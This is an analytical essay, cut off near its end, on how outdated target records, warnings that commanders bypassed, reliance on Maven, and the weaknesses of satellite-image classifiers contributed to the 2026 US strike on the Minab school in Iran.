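A target record describes a building as it was when somebody last examined it. If a navy hands a barracks over to a school, the function code remains naval until an analyst notices the change and the organisation responsible for the record enters a new code. Until then, the record looks correct to anyone who opens it. Its date may also mislead if the database stores only the date of the latest edit. If an analyst corrects the spelling of a place name in 2025, a function code based on a 2013 photograph will look recent.

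The US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs", according to Bloomberg's June 2026 article in the Los Angeles Times. Its replacement, MARS, is supposed to automate more of the updating that staff still often do by hand, but the move is years behind schedule. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source and the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists.

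According to the doctrine, targeting happens in many places at once and "no single interoperable solution has emerged". At least two of the systems where analysts write remarks about images have historically not been connected to the target database. A better database might include those remarks, but it still wouldn't include a change that nobody had noticed.

Targeting records seem to fall further behind for countries where war looks less likely. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that Syria was a low priority until the mid-2010s, when some of the targeting data on it proved to be 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the data by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began a similar effort to update records on several thousand targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence.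 The critical updates took more than a year.

Analysts preparing for the Iran war had less than a year and could not update everything before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN. The law professor Adil Haque, quoted by Reed (2026) in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, noted that the intelligence on many Iranian targets was more than a decade old.

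### A simple model of ageing

Suppose that 1 per cent of the sites in a database change use each year, at random, and that nobody updates the records. The share of records that are wrong after *t* years is:

share wrong = 1 − 0.99^t

That gives about 7 per cent after 7 years and 12 per cent after 13. The 1 per cent rate is illustrative, since nobody has published a real one, and the results depend heavily on the rate chosen.

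| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 7 years | Wrong after 13 years | Wrong after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 1% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| 2% | 13% | 23% | 33% |

At the 1 per cent rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 68 wrong entries after 7 years and 122 after 13. Most of these errors would be less serious than listing a school as a military target. A naval store that has become a naval workshop is still military, and an abandoned barracks may have nobody in it.

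The model also treats every site as equally likely to change, which is unrealistic. A missile silo is rarely converted to another use, but a navy can easily give up a building at the edge of a base, beside a public road. The wrong entries will therefore tend to be for the buildings that civilians can most easily move into.

Regular reviews would keep the share of wrong records low. If analysts checked every record every two years and caught every change, no more than 2 per cent would ever be wrong. If each review caught only half of the errors, the share would stop rising once its peaks reached about 4 per cent. But the 4 per cent figure assumes that each review has an even chance of catching an error that an earlier one missed. If reviewers all start from the same old photograph and description, they will probably miss the same errors.

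### The school before the war

Satellite images from 2013 show the building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school inside the same compound as the IRGC base, according to The New Arab. Reed, citing the same CNN report, adds that images showed a fence between the school and the rest of the base by 2016, and a separate entrance for the school. For the Los Angeles Times investigation *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Bloomberg's reporters examined commercial satellite images and concluded that work on the walls and entrances was apparently complete by 2017. The dates are compatible, since builders may have put up a fence first and finished the walls later.

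Children may have been attending before the fence went up. Lawyers for the victims' families told a Tehran court that the school had operated since September 2015, according to the Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The United States did not appear at the hearing, so nobody challenged the claim. But the lawyers produced enrolment records and two official school codes, which an outside investigator could check.

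The school's use became easier to see over the next few years. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Independent. Bloomberg describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. Anyone looking up the address could also have found the school without satellite imagery, because it had its own website. Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the site that placed the school next to an IRGC compound.

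In 2019 an American analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The analyst wrote about them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, and the information never reached military commanders.

The reports differ slightly on what the analyst had understood. Bloomberg's sources mention changes and modifications. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed several years ago that the building appeared to be a school, and told one other person. Nobody has published the remark itself. If it only described a new wall, somebody still had to work out what the wall meant, whereas a remark that identified a school needed only to be passed on as a correction to the organisation that controlled the record. The published accounts mention no request for a correction.

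Other people reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none updated the database. Either they didn't recognise the school, or they did and, like the first analyst, left the official entry unchanged. Better training in reading images would help only with the first problem.

The compound changed again between 2022 and 2024, when a clinic near the school was walled off, The Independent reports. By then, an analyst still relying on the 2013 boundary might have been wrong about both buildings.

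The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery that had not been updated in seven years. The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the error, because an image from 2019 should have shown the wall, the separate entrance and the pitch, which all appear in earlier pictures. If the seven-year figure is right, the officials had a photograph of a school and a record that described a naval facility, and they relied on the record.

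### The warnings before the strike

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault on Iran. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse the Iranian military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy ranked high as a target because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the demand shortened the time for finalising targets.

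Three sources told CNN that senior military officials received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab, these messages were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", because the commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the sources believe the decision to go ahead directly contributed to the strike on the school.

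If this account is right, the loss of the analyst's observation in the wrong computer system was only part of the failure at Minab. The commanders never received that specific observation, but they did receive a general warning that the data was old. US rules on expired target intelligence already covered this situation.

Bloomberg reported in June that Central Command did vet targets before the operations against Iran. This doesn't necessarily contradict CNN. The command may have vetted only part of the list, or the agencies may have voted on Minab using the old file. The record of their votes would show which happened, but it isn't public.

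The commanders' reluctance to wait is also understandable, since a proper update of the North Korean targets had taken more than a year. But a quick check of each target against a recent image would have been much faster. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take about 167 hours, or one long working day for twenty analysts.

### From the database to the school

The Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", which leaves it unclear whether people or software recommended it.

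In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. The work includes assessing how well the targets fit the aims of an operation, and a planner could spend hours on that without checking whether a naval building was still naval. The shorter preparation time matters most if staff used to notice such changes while preparing the list, and the officials' account doesn't establish how often they did.

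The Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm after the 2021 Kabul drone strike, and these teams might also have questioned the target. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating how many non-combatants were present and developing less risky ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. Staff across several of them fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team went from 10 people to 1.

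No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised questions about the site. A team that mapped the surroundings of the naval base would have had a good chance of finding the school, because the school had a website and appeared on public maps as a place with a pitch. But a single officer with more than a thousand targets to check would probably not have reached it.

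Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, the start of the Iranian working week. The school had 403 pupils and 36 staff, according to the lawyers in Tehran.

On present evidence, the Minab strike resulted from misclassifying the school as a military site, although early reports left some doubt about the intended target. KSL's republication of CNN's March account, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, summarised it as a strike intended for a nearby IRGC facility. That could describe a weapon that missed or a file with the wrong coordinates. Officials who took part in the inquiry have since told Bloomberg that the school site was itself classified as military. Their account also fits the damage better, since the school took a direct hit during a series of precise strikes.

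Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. The school stands on land that once belonged to the base, and the base next door was in use. But by then the school had had its own wall and entrance for about nine years, so activity at the base is little evidence of how the school was being used.

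### How many missiles and how many dead

Published counts of the missiles range from one to three. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Independent, using satellite images, counted one direct hit on the school. Survivors told the court in Tehran about three successive blasts. These accounts may all be honest, since a satellite image can show damage to a roof more clearly than a hit in a yard, and children inside a classroom could not easily have told an explosion at the school from one at the base next door.

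The death tolls vary more, and some of the figures count only children.

| Reported deaths | Attributed to | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Reuters, March |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen, July |
| About 120 children, nearly 200 people in all | No source given for the estimate | Los Angeles Times, June |
| More than 150 people, including at least 123 children | No source given for the count | Los Angeles Times, later investigation |
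| 168 people in all | Lawyers for the families | Tehran Times, November |

American outlets gave other death tolls in March. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 people killed, most of them children.

Early reports gave 168 as the number of children killed, while later ones gave it as the total death toll. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian television, lists 168 people killed, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. Bloomberg also put the number of children at no fewer than 123. Most likely, someone mistook the total for the number of children in the first weeks, and others repeated the mistake. The best current estimate therefore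 seems to be about 168 deaths, including about 123 children, though it rests mainly on Iranian sources.

An independent list of names supports the scale of the death toll, if not the exact total. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group recorded the names and ages of the dead from public information, and reports that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed.

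### The dispute over software

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI built into Maven, and that this was one of several causes, along with the rush, the gaps in the information about the site and the staffing cuts. Some expected the AI to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why their colleagues expected this.

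Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson added that there was no evidence the company's software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

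Palantir's statement and the officials' complaint can both be true. Software can work correctly and still lead an officer into a mistake, if it displays a wrong record and the officer assumes that no warning means the record is sound. Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies in target intelligence, which suggests that Maven lacked an adequate check of this kind in February. The company had staff at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the system running, so it should at least have been possible to ask them about this.

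CNN's sources say a Pentagon system did flag the old data and commanders overrode it, which makes it harder to explain why officers expected Maven to catch stale records. They may never have seen the other system's alerts, or they may have seen them and assumed that any target still in Maven had been cleared. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the inquiry's interviews with the people involved would be the obvious place to look for it.

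Others blamed people and institutions. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error probably resulted from a common human mistake in wartime, not from new technology. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions and called for reform within the US military. Crootof argued that the Pentagon deserves the blame rather than AI.

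The chronology strongly supports this view. The building had its military label while it was still part of the base, before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 and long before it made Maven central to its operations. In several reviews, people missed the school or failed to correct the entry. No public evidence suggests that an AI system assigned or altered the label.

Software may still have made a difference. Maven helped a small staff prepare a very large number of strikes quickly. In a slower campaign, somebody might have cleared the warnings before the same error led to a strike. But extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check. The CIA spent weeks on a single target in Belgrade without any AI and still bombed an embassy.

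The officials who ruled out new technology in March spoke within two weeks of the strike, before the investigators had submitted their report. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry and spoke months later, so their account of overreliance deserves more weight. However, they remained anonymous, shared only part of what they knew, and may have had an interest in shifting some of the blame to a contractor's product. The evidence so far best supports the view that the uncorrected record and the decision to bypass the warnings were the main causes, and that trust in Maven probably removed a chance to catch the mistake.

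There is much less evidence about language models. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's Claude "does not directly create targets", but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Claude may therefore have handled material about Minab, but no published report shows that it did, whether by summarising the site's file, ranking the site or recommending it for the first day. Identifying a point of interest is also not the same as selecting a target, and the site was already in the database, so no software was needed to find it.

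An expert witness in Tehran told the court that a senior Pentagon official had acknowledged the use of Maven in the war. American officials have openly confirmed this, but it shows only that the system was used in the campaign. To connect a language model with the school, investigators would need logs of what staff asked about the site, the model's output and who read it. If the model had received only the old record, it would probably have described a naval facility. If it had also received the 2019 remark, its output would be a good test of whether the tool could have helped. But the remark was in a separate system, and no account suggests that anyone gave it to a model.

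### The unreleased investigation

Officials told Bloomberg that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible and that he would accept the result of the Pentagon's inquiry, according to the Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News.

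According to Amnesty International, a White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Department of Defense would release a full report. The next day, news organisations reported the preliminary finding that the United States had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon then opened what the military calls a 15-6 investigation. Lonsdorf (2026) explained on NPR that the investigation was meant to determine how the mistake had happened and to confirm that the dead were civilians, since who had fired the missile was no longer the main question.

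Cooper ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, but it stayed at Central Command, which had carried out the strike. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, allowing only a handful of officers to see them, and that leaders had not ordered the usual final damage assessment. The secrecy mattered because commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the findings to avoid a similar strike.

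Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was nearing its end. In June senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. He conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

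UN investigators have meanwhile reported reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

Another Bloomberg article, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times), reported that by mid-October Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. They had made no final decision on timing. The investigation was officially still under way, but officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

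That official status could matter because a provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. The Senate's draft would also force the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a common text in October.

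The elections are over, and the report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and will be able to open their own investigations when the new members take their seats in January. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said vigorous oversight of the Pentagon would be the committee's top priority, according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. In May he pressed Cooper on why the United States had not acknowledged this strike as quickly as it had earlier mistakes.

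Iran has also gone to court in the United States and four European countries, Sputnik reports. An American or European judge could in principle order the disclosure of documents, but governments have strong protection against such suits, and a military would be very reluctant to hand over a target file. For now, the public can check only the wall, the playground, the website and the damage. The accounts of the 2019 remark, the bypassed warnings and the trust in Maven all depend on anonymous sources.

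## Judging a building's use from satellite images

Satellite images showed the wall, the separate entrance and the playground at Minab for years before the strike, so software that reads such images might have recognised the school. But judging a building's use is harder than finding a tank or a missile launcher, which mainly requires matching a shape. The software has to guess the use from the building's exterior, and a school can look much like a clinic or a barracks.

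Recognising an object correctly may not show how it is used. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, a US Army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The tank's condition didn't matter in an exercise, but in a war an analyst would want to know whether it could still be driven.

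The published accuracy figures for Maven are old and mostly measure how well it identifies objects. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, in the first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. In test results published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images were mainly of deserts, and Maven did worse in other terrain.

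The two tests probably used different images and tasks, so their results don't show a decline. Image software has improved a great deal since the tests, and no newer figures seem to be public, so the 60 per cent is a poor guide to Maven today. Neither figure measures how well Maven could tell a school from a barracks.

### How a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. To train one, developers collect pictures that already have labels, such as "school" or "hospital". The program gives each picture a probability for every category. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the listed label a little more probable, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures. A common measure of the error on one picture is

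error = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the program gave to the listed label. Afterwards the developers test the program on pictures they had held back.

The formula measures error against the label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a picture of a school is labelled "naval facility". A program that gives "school" 99 per cent and "naval facility" 1 per cent has an error of 4.6. If the probabilities were reversed, the error would be only 0.01, so the algorithm pushes the program towards the wrong answer.

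Labels for satellite images often come from public maps. For example, Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) built Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images from 207 countries, with support from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They chose 62 categories of building and land use, including educational institutions, police stations and military facilities, and took possible locations for each from maps that volunteers edit. Online workers looked at an image of each location and marked whether the listed category was there. Others then drew a box around each site, and another group graded the boxes. In all, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the work.

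These checks could remove only errors visible from above. The workers rejected many listed wind farms in the United States, probably because thin towers are hard to see from directly overhead. A worker asked to confirm a police station saw an ordinary roof and already knew that the building was labeled a police station on the map.

Labels can also be wrong because a building's use changes over time. OpenStreetMap may have only one label for a place, for its current use, while the collection often has several images of it, with an average of 3.8 years between the first and the last. If a barracks became a school between those images, a single label will be wrong for some of them.

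If an army trained a classifier on its own target database, some new images would have outdated labels. One outdated record among thousands would do little harm, but the buildings that armies and navies give up tend to be at the edges of bases. The classifier could therefore learn from several such records that a walled building with a sports pitch, next to a base, is military.

The usual test of a classifier wouldn't reveal that it had learned outdated labels if the test labels came from the same database as the training labels. In the earlier model of ageing records, 12 per cent of entries were wrong after 13 years. A classifier that correctly identified every building's present use would agree with that database only 88 per cent of the time, while one that reproduced all the outdated labels would score 100 per cent. If staff then added the classifier's answers to the file, the old errors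 would look as if imagery had newly confirmed them. No public account shows that an army has trained a classifier this way.

### What the 2017 models got right

Christie and colleagues trained several models on their collection. The table compares one that used only the images, one that also used metadata (such as the date, rough location and size of the box), and one that used only the metadata.

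The scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "police station" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real police stations that it finds. With P for precision and R for recall, the combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Swimming pool | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
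| Prison | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Educational institution | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Police station | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The models did best on things that can be identified almost by shape alone, such as swimming pools, which appear as blue rectangles. Police stations are harder to identify because they can look like any medium-sized building with a car park. An F1 score of 0.24 could mean that the model found 24 per cent of the police stations and that 24 per cent of the buildings it labelled as police stations were police stations.

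The oddest result was for military facilities, where a model given only metadata scored 0.43, about three-quarters of the score of a model given only images. This may be because bases are large and so have large bounding boxes, or because the collection contains more bases from some regions than from others. Christie and colleagues included the metadata-only model partly to measure such bias. A developer who saw only the score of 0.66 for images and metadata together might think the model was better at reading images than it was.

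The published results don't show which categories the models confused with each other, so we don't know how often a model misclassified a school as a military facility, the number that would matter most for targeting.

### Learning the neighbourhood instead of the building

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review of the problem, gives the example of a model that is meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies on the background instead. If most of the military buildings in a training set stand behind a perimeter wall with watchtowers, a model can classify them correctly by detecting the wall. It may then label a prison or a school on former base land as military.

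A high overall score can hide the fault. At the invented naval base on Harbour Road, a model that judged each building only by the outer wall would classify 23 of the 24 correctly and get only the clinic wrong.

Developers sometimes deliberately give a model information about a building's surroundings. *Predicting building types and functions at transnational scale* (2024) describes a model whose inputs include the land-use class of the area around a building, such as industrial. This usually helps, because most buildings in an industrial zone are industrial or commercial, but it makes the model more likely to misclassify the few houses there.

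Software that assesses disaster damage provides evidence of how strongly a building's surroundings can influence a model's judgement of it. Damaged buildings tend to stand together, so a model can score well by judging the neighbourhood rather than each building. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, examined nine models on images from before and after disasters. The models were right 94 to 96 per cent of the time on buildings that matched their neighbours. Only 3.6 per cent of the buildings clearly differed from their neighbours, so failures on those buildings hardly affected the overall scores.

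To find out what the models relied on, the researchers cut buildings out of one scene and pasted them onto empty ground in another, without changing the buildings' pixels. They tested seven of the models this way and left out floods because the official damage scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building.

- When they moved an intact building among badly damaged ones, the models called it damaged in 73 to 87 per cent of cases.
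- When they moved a damaged building among intact ones, the models still called it damaged in only 11 to 23 per cent.
- When they removed the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at 56 to 89 per cent of the empty spots.

Cropping the picture tightly around the building reduced the first error, false reports of damage, to 4 or 5 per cent. But it also lowered the overall score from 0.785 to 0.744, because the surroundings contain useful information. The model using cropped pictures still missed 38 to 46 per cent of the destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones, perhaps because its training data included few such cases. A compromise that combined each existing model with two others, one of them trained on pictures with swapped surroundings, cut the false damage reports in the first test by 40 to 69 per cent.

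The experiment was about damage, and no similar test with watchtowers or barracks seems to be public. The problem could well be worse when judging whether a building has a military use, because damage leaves marks on the building, while a navy office and a school office may have the same roof.

### Newer models and unfamiliar places

Older systems could already assign a function to every building in a city. In *Identifying every building's function in large-scale urban areas with multi-modality remote-sensing data*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) mapped the functions of 1.6 million buildings in Shanghai with 82 per cent accuracy. They used images, building heights and night-time lights, with labels from volunteer maps. If that accuracy holds across the city, the map gives about 290,000 buildings the wrong function.

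Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are more flexible, but they don't yet seem reliable at this task. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on sorting buildings into eight functions, including educational, medical and government or emergency use. Without special training, the models correctly classified 75 to 91 per cent of the buildings, but their average F1 score, with all eight functions weighted equally, was only 21 to 30 per cent.

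A model can have high accuracy and a low average F1 because most buildings are houses. If 90 per cent of the buildings in a test are residential, a model that labels every building residential will be 90 per cent accurate. Its average F1 over eight functions will be only 12 per cent, because it scores zero on the other seven. Extra training on the task raised accuracy to 93 per cent, but the better of the two retrained models still had an average F1 of only 37 per cent. The uncommon buildings include schools, clinics and police stations, which are the ones a planner most needs to identify.

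Tehrani and colleagues took the test's labels from OpenStreetMap as it stood when they downloaded it, so a label may be newer than the image. Only about 14 per cent of the buildings had a usable label. The five models were fairly small and publicly downloadable, so stronger commercial systems may do better. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models on 28 kinds of satellite-image task and still found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness.

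Models also lose accuracy in places unlike those in their training data. *WILDS* (2020) turned Functional Map of the World into a test of this, with separate scores for five regions and images from different years. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models were generally least accurate in Africa, which had the second-smallest number of training images. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) also uses the test and reports accuracy in the worst region alongside the average. The original Functional Map of the World has only 540 sequences of images from Iran, compared with 18,750 from the United States.

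### Finding schools from space

The most relevant civilian work is an effort to find schools. Giga, a project of the UN children's agency UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, aims to connect every school to the internet by 2030, but first it has to locate them. Kenya has coordinates for only about 7,000 of its roughly 33,000 schools.

Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024) trained models for ten African countries to tell whether a square of land 300 metres across contains a school (*Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*). Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026) trained models to draw a box around the school buildings in images of the United States (*Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*), and Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026) did the same for Lesotho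 (*Signal from Space*).

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten African countries, one model for each | 87–97% | 92–100% |
| United States, best model with 100 hand-labelled images | 78% | 86% |
| Lesotho, US model without local training | 30% | 47% |
| Lesotho, US model after training on 200 local images | 84% | 95% |

The African figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because finding the right square is easier than drawing the right box. The figures within Lesotho can be compared with each other, though, and there a modest amount of local training greatly improved the results. The African models also transferred best between neighbouring countries. Detectors can also fail by flagging too many buildings. One model in the US study, originally trained to outline buildings in general, found 83 per cent of the schools by flagging practically every building, and only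 2 per cent of its flags were right.

Many of the labels the developers took from official school records were faulty. Some coordinates marked the gate or the nearest road, and some governments had entered the centre of the district for schools whose location they didn't know. Some of the American coordinates were in the sea. Tingzon and colleagues therefore reviewed the school images by hand and removed those where they couldn't tell the school from the buildings around it. The US study also left ambiguous cases out of its test. Both sets of scores therefore measure performance on recognisable schools, and a detector would probably do worse on a school in a former barracks.

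A model that is precise in a test may be less precise when it searches a whole country. The African tests had one school for every two other places. In Senegal the model found 99.7 per cent of the schools with 94 per cent precision, so it wrongly flagged about 3.2 per cent of the other places. Suppose a search covers 10,000 squares and only 200 contain a school. At the same rates, the model would find about 199 of them and wrongly flag about 312 other squares, so its precision would fall to 39 per cent.

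The map of Senegal had 12,352 predicted schools, and 5,369 of them had no officially recorded school within 250 metres. Officials think about 20 per cent of the country's schools lack a recorded location. If the 9,033 schools on the official list are the other 80 per cent, about 2,260 schools are missing from it, which would explain fewer than half of the unmatched predictions. Wrong official coordinates probably explain some more. Other unmatched predictions are likely to be mistakes, since hospitals, mosques and government buildings can look like schools from above.

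### The cost of each error

For Giga, it is worse to miss a school than to find a false one. Pupils at a missed school may go without a connection, while a false find costs somebody a look at the map or a wasted journey. Tingzon and colleagues therefore set their models to maximise F2, a score that gives recall more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

For an army, the harm from each kind of error depends on what the software is used to detect. If it is used to detect schools so that planners can avoid them, a missed school may lead to the deaths of children, while a false detection may delay an attack or leave a real barracks standing. High recall therefore makes sense here too. If the software is used to detect barracks, the worst error is a false detection, because the building may be a school. A setting that finds nearly every barracks but also produces many false detections would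 then be dangerous.

The absence of a school warning can also be weak evidence that a building isn't a school. If the detector rarely flags other buildings, its failure to flag a site multiplies the odds that the site is a school by roughly 1 minus its recall, the share of schools it detects. The odds fall to a twentieth with the locally trained Lesotho model, which has 95 per cent recall, but only by about half with the model that had no local training, which has 47 per cent. Even a building reliably ruled out as a school could be a clinic or a block of flats rather than a military site.

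### Comparing images over time

Change detection compares two images of the same place. Software first lines them up so that each building falls on the same pixels in both. For one Turkish town, Guo and colleagues shifted an image that was up to 5 metres out of line with the building outlines. A simple program then subtracts one image from the other, but this also picks up changes in snow, shadows and parked cars. Newer programs use the same neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures, then compare the lists. A classifier uses the difference to assign a label, such as "destroyed" or "no damage".

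That classifier also needs labels. If it was trained on earthquake damage, it can detect a collapsed roof but has no category for a barracks that has become a school. Training a classifier to recognise changes of use would take many pairs of images from before and after known conversions, which are much rarer than damaged houses. Even for disasters, the vision-language models that Tehrani and colleagues tested identified the change correctly in only 23 to 62 per cent of cases without special training, and in about 90 per cent with it.

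A change detector can pick out a new wall, a second gate or a football pitch, and an analyst can then ask why somebody built it. The detector will miss a school that moves into an old office without altering the outside. It will also flag many buildings that have a new roof but the same occupants.

More frequent images can help, because some buildings are used on a regular schedule. Christie and colleagues suggest that a model might tell offices from flats by checking whether the car park is full during business hours. In their tests of a model that relied on images alone, using all the available images of a site instead of one raised the average F1 from 0.62 to 0.68.

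The earlier image in the comparison should date from when somebody last confirmed the building's use. At Minab, comparing images from 2013 and 2018 would have shown the new wall and the playground, but comparing images from 2019 and 2026 might have shown little change at the school itself. An analyst could easily have taken that lack of change as support for the naval label, although the building was already a school in 2019.

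## Why review lets a wrong label through

Several people reviewed the Minab site in the years before the strike, and none of them corrected its naval label. A long chain of approvals protects well only if the reviewers miss different things, so that one can catch what another missed.

### Three reviewers or one

Suppose that three reviewers check every proposed target and that each catches 80 per cent of the wrong labels. If they check independently, an error gets through only when all three miss it:

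0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

If all three reviewers rely on the same record, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case, 20 per cent of errors get through, as many as with one reviewer.

Most real reviews probably fall between these extremes. Some wrong labels can't be detected from the file, for instance if a barracks became a school after the newest photograph was taken. Others are slips that a fresh reader might notice. The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong labels get through review. Its middle column assumes that half of the errors a single reviewer misses can't be detected from the file.

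| Reviewers | Independent checks | Half of the misses leave no trace | Same record, same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

In the middle column, the second reviewer catches 89 errors, the third catches 10 and the fourth catches one. Adding more reviewers can't bring the number of remaining errors below 100 unless someone checks information outside the file.

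Reviewers with different skills can catch even more errors than reviewers whose mistakes are independent. If a Persian speaker searching the web found every error that an imagery specialist missed, together they would catch every error. This is a good reason to include several professions in the chain, provided that someone is assigned to ask what the building is used for.

### Correct work on a false premise

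In the earlier Harbour Road example, the navy gave up a building that became a clinic. Suppose the target record still lists it as a naval store that is empty at night.

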